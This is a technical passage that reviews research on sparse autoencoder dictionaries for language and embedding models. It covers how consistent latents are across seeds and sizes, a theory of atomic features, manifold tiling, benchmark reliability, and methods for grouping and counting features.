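Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), trained dictionaries that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched latents between dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In dictionaries with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of latents were shared. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK dictionaries.

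Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had lacked information they carried, while others could only replace latents already there. They also used the second autoencoder that splits "Einstein" into more general parts, and found that latents in large dictionaries often break down into latents like those in small ones. They concluded that the latents are neither a complete list of features nor indivisible.

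Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could cause the disagreement between seeds. Many different tilings cover the same manifold equally well, so each training run might produce a different one.

This explanation doesn't work for an evenly tiled circle in a plane. If two dictionaries each place n latents evenly around the circle, every latent in one is within 180/n degrees of a latent in the other. With four or more latents, that is at most 45 degrees, so every latent has a match with a similarity above 0.7. The explanation becomes possible in three dimensions, where a dictionary with two latents per axis can be rotated so that one of its latents has a similarity of only 0.58 with the nearest latent in the unrotated set. Instability can also arise without manifolds, since a dictionary with room for only some of the rare features may learn different ones on each run.

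### A theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg, argues that there is a fixed set after all. (The same three researchers proved the k² bound on linear reading.) Their postulate is that every activation is a sum of at most K out of M fixed directions, called atoms, with nonnegative strengths. The atoms must also be distinct enough to tell apart. For any list v of strengths with at most 2K nonzero entries, positive or negative,

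‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖,

where the columns of A are the atoms and γ is a positive constant. Two different sets of at most K strengths then never produce the same activation.

Their first theorem is about alternative dictionaries that also reproduce every activation exactly and satisfy the same condition. It assumes that every group of K atoms occurs together, with strengths that vary freely. Under this assumption, no alternative of any size can reproduce the activations with fewer than K active latents per input. An alternative with M latents and K active per input must consist of the same atoms. One with fewer than M latents must use at least 2K on some inputs.

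For K = 1, this is almost obvious. If each input contains exactly one of 100 atoms, a dictionary of 99 latents can't give every atom its own direction, so it must sometimes combine two latents. For larger K, each atom is written as a combination of the rival's latents. Because any K atoms can occur together, all the latents they need must fit within a single active group. If that group has fewer than 2K members, each atom can be paired with its own latent by a version of Hall's marriage theorem (which gives the condition for pairing every member of one group with a different member of another). The rival therefore has at least M latents, so it isn't smaller.

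Real dictionaries are inexact and too small to hold every atom. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers such dictionaries when their error is within a constant factor of the best possible. As these dictionaries grow, they recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common.

An example with two atoms per input shows why. If the dictionary accurately reconstructs French legal texts, some pair of its latents must span nearly the same plane as the "French" and "legal" atoms. Another pair must do the same for the "French" and "recipe" atoms. The two planes share only the "French" direction, so the latent common to both pairs must point along it.

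An atom is guaranteed to be recovered if its frequency exceeds a constant C times the summed frequency of all atoms beyond rank N. With the earlier power law pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), the number of guaranteed atoms grows as N^(α/(1+α)). At α = 0.7 and N = 131,072, it is about 100 even if C is 1, and the proof requires a larger C. The theorem alone would therefore allow nearly all of the latents to be something other than atoms. Peng and colleagues expect the true number of recovered atoms to be much higher, and their simulations support this.

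The condition on directions already excludes tiling, so neither theorem is evidence against manifolds. If K is at least 2, any four atoms must be linearly independent, so no more than two can lie in a plane. A plane circle centred on the origin can't satisfy the postulate. Suppose one text contains only "June", another only "December", and their activations are exactly opposite. The activations sum to zero, but their sum is also a nonnegative combination of at most 2K atoms, which can't be zero under the condition. A circle displaced from the origin avoids this contradiction, but the three-dimensional space it spans can still hold at most three atoms.

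### Latents that persist in larger dictionaries

The recovery principle predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on Google's gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions), two models that turn a text into a single vector, mainly for search. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. They matched latents one to one, again with a threshold of 0.7.

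| Latents | Matched under a second seed, same size (Gemini) | Matched at every larger size (Gemini) | Matched at every larger size (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The new results may not conflict with those of Paulo and Belrose. In the second column, small dictionaries agree closely across seeds and larger ones agree much less. The 30 percent agreement that Paulo and Belrose found at 131,000 latents could fit the same trend, although the models differ.

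The number of persistent latents also grows with dictionary size, as the theory predicts. When the dictionary grows eightfold, from 4,096 to 32,768 latents, the number rises by a factor of 5.3 for Gemini and 4.5 for Nemotron. Those factors are somewhat overstated, because a latent in the larger dictionary has to match in only two other dictionaries, while one in the smaller has to match in five. Latents that fire more often are more likely to persist. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, when one persistent and one non-persistent latent are chosen at random, the persistent one fires more often in about 80 to 92 percent of pairs.

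Latents that tile a manifold could also pass this test. Suppose a small dictionary spaces eight latents evenly around a circle and a large one spaces 24. Each of the eight lies within 7.5 degrees of one of the 24, a cosine similarity above 0.99. All eight would count as persistent, even though the larger dictionary has only tiled the same feature more finely.

Matching latents by when they fire is stricter. If one rare on-off latent fires only on texts where another also fires, their correlation is roughly the square root of the ratio of the smaller frequency to the larger, so a tile whose range had shrunk to a third would have a correlation of only 0.58 with the original. By this measure, at the same threshold of 0.7, 59.7 percent of the Gemini latents and 66.4 percent of the Nemotron latents at size 4,096 had a match at every larger size. So most of these latents have counterparts that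 are not much narrower, even in a dictionary 32 times as large.

But the roughly 3,000 persistent latents from the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 would make up only about 2 percent of the largest dictionary. Crowding out concerns how training uses the other 98 percent. A larger dictionary could keep every broad latent from a smaller one and still use most of its new latents for ever finer tiles.

### The latents without a match

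About 27 percent of the Gemini latents at size 4,096 have no match in at least one larger dictionary. Randomness in training might explain around half of these, since 13 percent have no match in a dictionary of the same size trained with another seed. The sparsity level also matters. When Peng and colleagues trained another dictionary of 4,096 latents with 128 active instead of 32, it had no match for 28 percent of the original Gemini latents and 20 percent of the Nemotron ones.

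Some of the remainder are probably combination latents, which Peng and colleagues call molecules. One latent in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 fires on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on the Transformers film franchise. They rebuilt its direction from 17 latents of the largest dictionary, with a squared error of about 5 percent. If the 131,072 latents in that dictionary pointed in random directions, choosing the best 17 one at a time would leave a squared error of more than 85 percent, so the dictionary's size alone doesn't explain the fit. The separate meanings appear to have separate latents in the largest dictionary.

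This is the reverse of the Einstein example, where a latent from a large dictionary split into more general concepts. Both decompositions can be accurate, so being able to split a direction doesn't show which level is basic.

Even the 70 percent that do match may not be indivisible features. An equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.707 with each of them, so it would count as a match for either.

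Simulations suggest how dictionaries behave when the postulate is true. Peng and colleagues built data from 4,096 random atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight present at a time. When the dictionaries had the right sparsity level and the atom frequencies followed a suitable power law, the firing patterns of about 94 to 96 percent of latents persisted, even at a stricter threshold of 0.8. Persistence in the embedding models is well below this. Manifolds could explain the gap, but so could a poorly chosen sparsity level or far more atoms than the largest dictionary has latents.

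### Dictionaries trained on different texts

If features belong to the model, dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts. Peng and colleagues split their datasets into those built from Wikipedia and those that weren't, and separately into two random groups. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on each part and on the full collection. Between 26 and 59 percent of latents matched, depending on the pair of dictionaries. For principal components computed from the same texts, the median match rate was 1 percent and the rate never exceeded 15 percent.

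Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because small changes in the data can rotate components of similar variance into one another. Training with a second seed on the same texts would be a more useful comparison. Peng and colleagues did not report one at this size, but the results for neighbouring sizes in the table suggest that between 55 and 87 percent of latents would match. Changing the texts therefore seems to remove some matches beyond those lost by changing the seed.

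Dorrell gives a reason to expect dictionaries trained on different text to differ, even if the model's features are fixed. He applied an L1 dictionary trained on English web text to other kinds of text. On French Wikipedia, a latent for French loan words fired every time a latent for words like "as" did. An optimal L1 dictionary for French would not contain such a pair, so the training text affects how a dictionary divides up the same activations.

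A stricter version of the matching test counts a pair only if neither latent has a second candidate above 0.7 in the other dictionary. A latent on a plane circle tiled by eight or more evenly spaced latents would always have at least two candidates, so it would fail. The stricter test lowered the range of match rates only slightly, from 26–59 percent to 25–57 percent. Few of the shared latents can therefore belong to fine tilings of simple circles, which agrees with the scarcity of live near-duplicates in Gemma Scope. Coarser tilings could still pass. For example, adjacent months on the rippled loop described earlier have a similarity of 0.68, just below the threshold.

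The largest dictionaries of the two embedding models also share about 11,000 latents, or 8 percent of each dictionary, with a firing correlation of at least 0.7. At a looser threshold of 0.5, they share about 27,000, including latents for trade tariffs and trigonometric half-angle identities. This is considerable overlap for models from different developers, but most latents have no counterpart even at the looser threshold.

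### Parent features that vanish and return

Peng and colleagues use three perpendicular atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog", to explain why a broad feature that has split should return in a large enough dictionary. With one latent, the dictionary learns mostly "pet", with a little "cat" and "dog". With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no single latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn all three atoms, and a general pet latent returns. The third latent helps because the atoms' strengths vary between texts. A text may be mostly about pets in general and only slightly about cats, and a latent with a fixed mixture of the two can't represent that exactly.

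They looked for this pattern in word prefixes, cities grouped by country and continent, and species grouped by their place in the tree of life. For each category, they picked the single latent that best identified it and scored that latent on new examples. Average scores for both broad and narrow categories were highest in the dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

The return is clearest for words starting with "a". In the Gemini dictionary of 512 latents, the best latent for "a" fired on 96 percent of words starting with "ab". In the dictionary of 2,048, the best latent for "a" fired on only 24 percent of them, because a separate latent for "ab" fired on them instead. With 131,072 latents, the figure was back to 95 percent.

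However, the number of active latents had also risen from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. They acknowledge that allowing too few active latents may be the main cause of splitting. The experiment is good evidence that broad and narrow latents can coexist, but it only weakly supports the claim that a larger dictionary alone restores a lost parent latent.

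Under an L1 penalty, the parent latent should not return at any dictionary size. As with French legal text, one latent for "pet plus cat" incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for "pet" and "cat". Dorrell showed that at an L1 optimum, no latent fires only when another is active. This rules out the three-atom solution if the strengths of parent and child vary freely. He checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an L1 dictionary for GPT-2 small and found no violations. By contrast, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs, such as "potatoes" and "hash browns", in their largest Gemini dictionary.

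The two results are less contradictory than they look. Peng and colleagues required the parent to be active on roughly 70 percent or more of the child's texts, while Dorrell's condition applies to children that never fire without the parent. TopK also has no L1 penalty to push parent and child together. Even so, whether a dictionary has a latent for a broad feature seems to depend on the training objective as well as the model.

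### Dates and colours built from atoms

Peng and colleagues argue that correlations between the strengths of single-direction features are enough to produce the curves found in activations. This is the same idea as the circle built from twelve correlated months, except that in their account the curves don't depend on the features' directions.

Researchers embedded all 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" and picked out twelve latents related to months. They then discarded the latents' directions and computed principal components from the twelve activation strengths alone. These components reproduced the shape seen in the full embeddings. The same method worked with eight colour latents on 374 strongly coloured hex codes, and those latents also responded to colours in texts and paintings.

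Correlated strengths can therefore carry the shape of a manifold. But a dictionary that tiles the year would also have latents for the months, with neighbours overlapping. Some overlap or other variation in strength is necessary. If each latent fired only in its own month and always at the same strength, the twelve months would all be equally far apart, and nothing would make their principal components follow calendar order. We would therefore expect the same result from twelve atoms with correlated strengths and from a single circular feature covered by twelve tiles. Peng and colleagues also chose the latents and filtered the colours by inspection, so the result shows that such groups exist but doesn't show that every manifold has one.

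A much larger dictionary would better distinguish the two accounts. If the month features are atoms, it would still have about twelve month latents, perhaps plus some for specific holidays, whereas if the latents tile a continuous feature, it would gain latents for early and late January.

### From text embeddings to inner layers

All three tests used the final output of embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the inner layers of language models next. An embedding summarizes a whole text so that a search system can compare it with others, whereas an activation inside a language model belongs to one token and is used by later layers. Curves can therefore be useful in a language model in ways they may not be in an embedding model. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve of character counts helps it break lines, which a search system never has to do.

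But embeddings contain manifolds too, as Modell and colleagues showed with dates in an OpenAI embedding model. The difference may be in how many manifolds there are and how finely a dictionary tiles them. Repeating the persistence test on the seven sizes of Gemma Scope would be a fairly easy start. A low match rate would be hard to interpret because the largest dictionaries were trained unevenly, but a rate near 70 percent would show that the stability isn't unique to embeddings.

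## How to count and measure features when one feature has many latents

Suppose a dictionary has 100 latents. Ten of them never fire. Another 24 are evenly spaced around the circle of months, and 20 fire on different dog breeds, with directions like those in the earlier dog example. Five single-direction features have two latents each, which always fire together. Each of the remaining 36 latents follows its own single-direction feature.

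| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| All latents | 100 |
| Live latents | 90 |
| Live latents, after merging copies that always fire together | 85 |
| Live latents, after merging chains of neighbours with a similarity above 0.95 | 62 |
| Groups of latents about one subject | 43 |
| Dimensions spanned by those groups, added up | 63 |

Merging by direction combines the 24 month latents into one but leaves the dog breeds separate, because any two breeds have a similarity of only 0.5. Labeling every live latent would take 90 labels, while the discovery count is 62 if each dog breed counts as a feature and 43 if not.

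If training added 24 more latents to the circle of months, the first three counts would rise by 24 and the last three wouldn't change. Researchers could therefore detect tiling by comparing the number of live latents with the number of groups at several dictionary sizes. For a real dictionary, though, nobody knows in advance which latents belong together, and most published scores measure something else.

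### Reconstruction, matching and coverage

Explained variance compares a dictionary's error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

This score gives rare features almost no weight. If about 20 equally strong features are present in each input, a feature that occurs in one input in a million accounts for about one part in 20 million of the variance. Missing a thousand such features would lower the score by about 0.00005.

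If the true directions are known, we can match them to latents. The recovery test that Korznikov and colleagues used lets several directions share one latent, which is how the earlier dictionary of ten latents could appear to recover 16 features. One-to-one matching lets each latent match at most one direction, so the ten latents could match at most ten features. It chooses the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. However, it doesn't settle whether the months should be listed as twelve features or as one.

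*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) judges dictionaries of 4,096 latents, trained on 16,384 artificial features, by the average similarity of latents and features paired one-to-one. An ideal dictionary containing exactly the first 4,096 features gets a perfect score of 1, although three quarters of the features have no latent. The average therefore measures how accurate the latents are but not how many of the features the dictionary covers.

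Language models trained on board games provide a test case between artificial data and ordinary text. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied a small model trained on the written moves of 16 million human chess games. They listed 768 properties of the board, one for each of the 12 types of piece on each of the 64 squares. For each property, they found the latent with the best F1 score, which combines how often the latent is right when it fires with the share of cases it detects. Coverage is the average of these best scores.

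The best dictionaries reached a coverage of 0.48 for these properties, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labels for the properties, but their success shows that the model represented nearly all of them.

Coverage measures one latent at a time, so a score of 0.48 doesn't mean that 52 percent of the properties were missing. In the ten-latent dictionary, the best latent for "some month" fires only when a month is present, but it fires in just a sixth of those cases, which gives an F1 of 0.29. Together, the six month latents detect every case.

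Karvonen and colleagues also combined latents in a score called board reconstruction. It predicts that a property is present whenever at least one latent fires that had at least 95 percent precision for that property on training games. Under this rule, the six latents for months detect "some month" perfectly, but none qualifies for "January", because the one that fires on it has only 50 percent precision. The rule works well when each latent covers part of a property, but not when a latent covers more than the property.

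### Dictionaries with random parts

A dictionary can get good scores even if training leaves part of it random. Korznikov and colleagues trained three such dictionaries as controls. The first has fixed random directions, so training changes only the encoder. The second has fixed random encoder weights, so training changes only the directions and the firing thresholds. In the third, called soft-frozen, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

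The table gives results, averaged over three seeds, for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately the best one or five latents predict a concept such as a person's profession, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether swapping latent values can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

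| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The researchers also had a language model describe when each latent fires and tested how well each description predicted the latent's firing. The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88, close to the fully trained dictionary's 0.90.

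Korznikov and colleagues say the controls match fully trained dictionaries, which seems too strong. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for causal editing. In the table, their lead in probing with five latents is between 0.05 and 0.13. Still, some of the tests hardly distinguish between dictionaries. On layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 for causal editing, with or without random parts.

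The soft-frozen control is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The control's latents could therefore move a long way towards real features and still fail the recovery test. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity to 0.31, the scores dropped only slightly, to 0.64 for probing with one latent and 0.68 for causal editing. The latents' freedom to move therefore probably explains only part of the result.

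Probing and the written descriptions test when a latent fires, which the encoder can still learn in the control with random directions. This control is therefore good evidence that high scores don't validate a latent's direction, but weaker evidence that its firing is meaningless. The control with a random encoder is a better test of firing, and only about 30 percent of its latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

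### How much the scores vary by chance

Small differences in score between dictionaries may be noise. Chanin audited six SAEBench benchmark scores by running each one five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, with a different random seed each time. If a score's standard deviation over those five runs is s, two single runs must differ by about 3.93s to be significantly different at the 95 percent level.

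| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two scores measure the effect of switching off latents. Spurious correlation removal measures whether this removes a bias deliberately built into a probe. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the latents for one class, such as a profession, harms the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes.

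In single-latent probing, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.03 higher than random directions, less than the 0.035 needed to tell two single runs apart on the five-dataset version. Averaging over seeds makes smaller differences detectable, but Korznikov and colleagues didn't find this lead significant. Similar scores on this test therefore don't show that the two dictionaries are equally good.

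The smallest reliable differences don't account for variation between training runs. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 metrics clearly separated the variants. On several of the other metrics, including single-latent probing with 5 datasets, a different variant scored best with each seed.

The two scores based on switching off latents had worse problems. With 500 latents switched off, both fell as training went on. On artificial data, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than an ideal one on spurious correlation removal with 10 latents switched off. Chanin recommends against using either score.

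Probe accuracy tracked the quality of the directions fairly well on the artificial data, but it reached its maximum too early. With 16 latents per probe, nearly every dictionary exceeded 99 percent accuracy on the single features it should have learned, even though the average similarity of the dictionaries' one-to-one pairs was only 0.56 to 0.79.

All of these artificial features have a single direction, so the audit doesn't show how tiling affects the scores. The effect can be calculated for the six month latents, though. If half of the test texts mention a month, the best single latent detects "some month" with an accuracy of 58 percent, barely better than guessing. The best five reach 92 percent, and all six reach 100 percent. A low score with one latent and a high score with several could therefore indicate tiling, although ordinary feature splitting would produce the same pattern.

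### Grouping latents by direction

To count groups of latents, we have to find them. One way is to cluster the latents by direction, as Engels and colleagues did to find the circles of days and months in GPT-2.

The method should work best on fine tilings. With 24 latents around a circle, each is so similar to the next that the method would link them into a ring. With six, neighbours have a similarity of 0.5, the same as two dog breeds in the example above, so no threshold could link the six without also linking the breeds. With four latents at right angles, neighbours have a similarity of 0 and opposite latents have −1, so the method would probably miss the group, even though the four latents reconstruct the circle perfectly.

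### Grouping latents by when they fire

Bhalla and colleagues group latents with the Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets. Each latent i has a state sᵢ, which is +1 if the latent is active and −1 if it isn't. The energy of a firing pattern is

E(s) = −Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − Σ hᵢsᵢ,

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents and the second over all latents. The probability of a pattern is proportional to e^(−E(s)), so patterns with low energy are common. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how latents i and j affect each other when all the others stay the same.

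If latent j switches on and nothing else changes, the odds that latent i is on change by a factor of e^(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about seven, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by about seven. If the coupling is zero, the two latents are independent given the states of the others. For example, latents for "plaintiff" and "contract" might often fire in the same texts only because both words are common in legal writing. If the dictionary also has a latent for legal writing, the coupling between the "plaintiff" and "contract" latents could be close to zero.

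According to Bhalla and colleagues, the signs of the couplings between latents show how a dictionary represents a manifold. If a small group captures the manifold, its latents fire together and their couplings are positive. If the manifold is shattered, its latents exclude one another and their couplings are negative. Dilution gives a mixture of signs, because neighbouring latents fire together and distant ones don't.

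The grouping procedure has four steps:

1. Record which latents fire on a large sample of activations.
2. Fit the numbers J and h. The exact probability requires a sum over every possible firing pattern, so the method instead fits how well the other latents predict each latent, with a penalty against unnecessary couplings.
3. Ignore the signs of the couplings and use a standard algorithm, Louvain community detection, to find groups of strongly coupled latents.
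4. Compute the principal components of each group's latent values, and check whether a few of them account for most of the variation.

The researchers applied the procedure to a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Llama 3.1 8B. It found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which they already knew about. It also found a group that was new to them, for the degree of uncertainty or measurement error in scientific text. These examples show that the method can find manifolds without labels, but they don't show what share of the manifolds it finds.

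The method works least well on diluted manifolds, and Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama dictionaries usually represent manifolds this way. The mixed couplings don't form clear groups, and a latent that responds to several subjects can link unrelated ones. The researchers call this kind of analysis a workaround until better dictionaries exist. Goodfire also doubts that grouping latents after training is the most efficient approach and is developing architectures designed to find manifolds.

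Mutual exclusion between latents is hard to test when the manifold is rare. Suppose two month latents each fire on one token in 10,000. If they were independent, we would expect them to fire together about once in 100 million tokens, so never seeing them do so in 10 million tokens would be almost no evidence that they exclude each other.

Negative couplings don't require a manifold either. A latent for "short" that has absorbed part of "starts with S" should not fire together with the main latent for S. Capture can also produce negative couplings. If four nonnegative latents at right angles reconstruct a circle, neighbours often fire together and opposite latents never do, so we would expect four positive couplings and two negative ones. That pattern looks more like dilution than capture. The signs are therefore a clue to how a group of latents represents its feature, but we still need other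 tests.

Groups of latents may be a more stable unit than individual latents. When Bhalla and colleagues compared dictionaries with different architectures, the directions of individual latents aligned only weakly, but the latents' activity on points from one manifold aligned strongly. Some of this agreement is expected, since any dictionary that reconstructs a manifold accurately must preserve its shape. The result still supports comparing dictionaries by the manifolds they represent instead of matching latents one at a time.

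### Dictionaries made of subspaces

Another option is to train a dictionary whose units already have several dimensions. The block-sparse dictionaries described earlier do this with blocks of a fixed size.

Bilinear autoencoders use latents that depend on the square of the activation. Thomas Dooms and Ward Gauderis had already used them to look for manifolds in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025). Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, developed a version in which latents can combine several directions. The value of such a composite latent is

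z = c₁(w₁·x)² + c₂(w₂·x)² + …

Suppose w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane of the months, and both coefficients are 1. For a month at angle θ and intensity r, the latent's value is r²cos²θ + r²sin²θ = r². This one latent responds equally to every month and more strongly as the intensity rises, so it detects the whole feature. To find the month, we project the activation onto w₁ and w₂. A penalty on the coefficients lets some latents use more directions than others.

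The autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of products of every pair of entries in the activation x, rather than x itself. For Gemma 2 2B that table would have about 5.3 million entries, so Dooms and colleagues compute the loss without constructing it. Because x and −x give the same table, the autoencoder couldn't distinguish an activation containing only June from one containing only December if the two activations were exactly opposite.

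Even this autoencoder might use three latents for one circle, because one latent is enough to detect the feature but not to reconstruct it accurately. The detector with value r² accounts for only half of the squared size of xxᵀ. The other half depends on the angle, and rebuilding it takes two more latents.

Dooms and colleagues report that multidimensional structures are very common in language models, and that composite latents systematically reduce reconstruction error. Their hand-picked examples from Qwen 3.5 include one latent that fires on years and another on words related to the United States. The United States latent forms clusters in three dimensions, so a multidimensional latent doesn't have to represent a continuous feature. They also found that autoencoders with different geometric constraints learned different latents but recovered the same overall subspace. This agrees with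 the finding that individual latents are less stable than the structures they represent together.

They also prove that squared latents are far more selective than linear ones, by a factor of about 10⁵⁶ in 1,024 dimensions at a threshold of 0.5. This isn't a strong reason to prefer squared latents, because the theorem applies the same threshold to a squared value and an unsquared one. The squared latent fires only when the dot product is above 0.71 or below −0.71, while the linear latent needs only 0.5. If both used a cutoff of 0.71 for the dot product, the squared latent would fire twice as often, because it responds in both directions.

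Methods designed for curved features can also reconstruct activations less accurately. On Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that SpaDE, the distance-based autoencoder described earlier, explained about 62 percent of the variance, while the dictionaries in their main analysis explained more than 85 percent.

### Steering with one latent

Steering means changing a model's activations to change its behaviour, often by adding a latent's direction. On a tiled manifold, this can give the wrong value. Suppose an activation represents January at strength 1, and we add the direction for April, 90 degrees away on the circle, also at strength 1. The result points halfway between February and March and is 41 percent too long. Adding more of the April direction moves the angle closer to April, but by 80 degrees the activation is almost six times its original length.

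Replacing the January contribution with April's would be better, because it keeps the activation on the circle. If several latents represent each month, all of them have to change together. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that moving activations off their manifolds helps explain why steering with single latents often works poorly. That is plausible, but the latent's direction could also be wrong for a reason unrelated to manifolds, such as hedging.

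### Checking whether a feature is missing

Failing to find a latent for a concept doesn't show that the dictionary lacks the feature, and it is even weaker evidence that the language model lacks it. A more careful check starts with a linear probe on the original activations. If the probe can't detect the concept, the model may not represent it at that layer, or may represent it in a form a linear probe can't read. If the probe can detect it, the next step is to train probes on small groups of latents. If a probe on one latent fails but a probe on ten succeeds, the dictionary represents the concept but has no single latent for it.

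Probes on groups of latents need a control, because a large dictionary may contain a few useful latents by chance. The dictionary with a random encoder reached an accuracy of 0.73 with five latents, so a similar result would be weak evidence that a trained dictionary had learned the concept. A probe on the reconstruction error can show whether the dictionary left out some of the information about a concept, though the dictionary may have reconstructed the rest.

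### What to report with a feature count

Researchers who report a feature count should give at least the dictionary size, the sparsity level, the number of live latents, and the number of tokens used to decide which were live. If they merge or group latents, they should give the rule and the threshold, and show how much the count changes at nearby thresholds. Repeating the count with other training seeds would show how much of the result is due to chance, and a control with random components would show how much of it appears without training. If the count comes from a list of concepts, it depends on who chose the list and whether the language model represents every concept on it.

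The evidence for calling something a feature also matters. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims, from claims that a feature is present in the activations to claims that it explains part of the network's computation. Most large counts of latents support only claims near the lower end.

For the dictionary of 100 latents, a useful summary would be: "Of 100 latents, 90 are live. They form 43 groups, two of which together contain 44 latents. One covers a circle in two dimensions, and the other covers 20 separate dog breeds." A reader who counts each breed as a feature could then add the 20 breeds to the other 42 groups and get 62 features.
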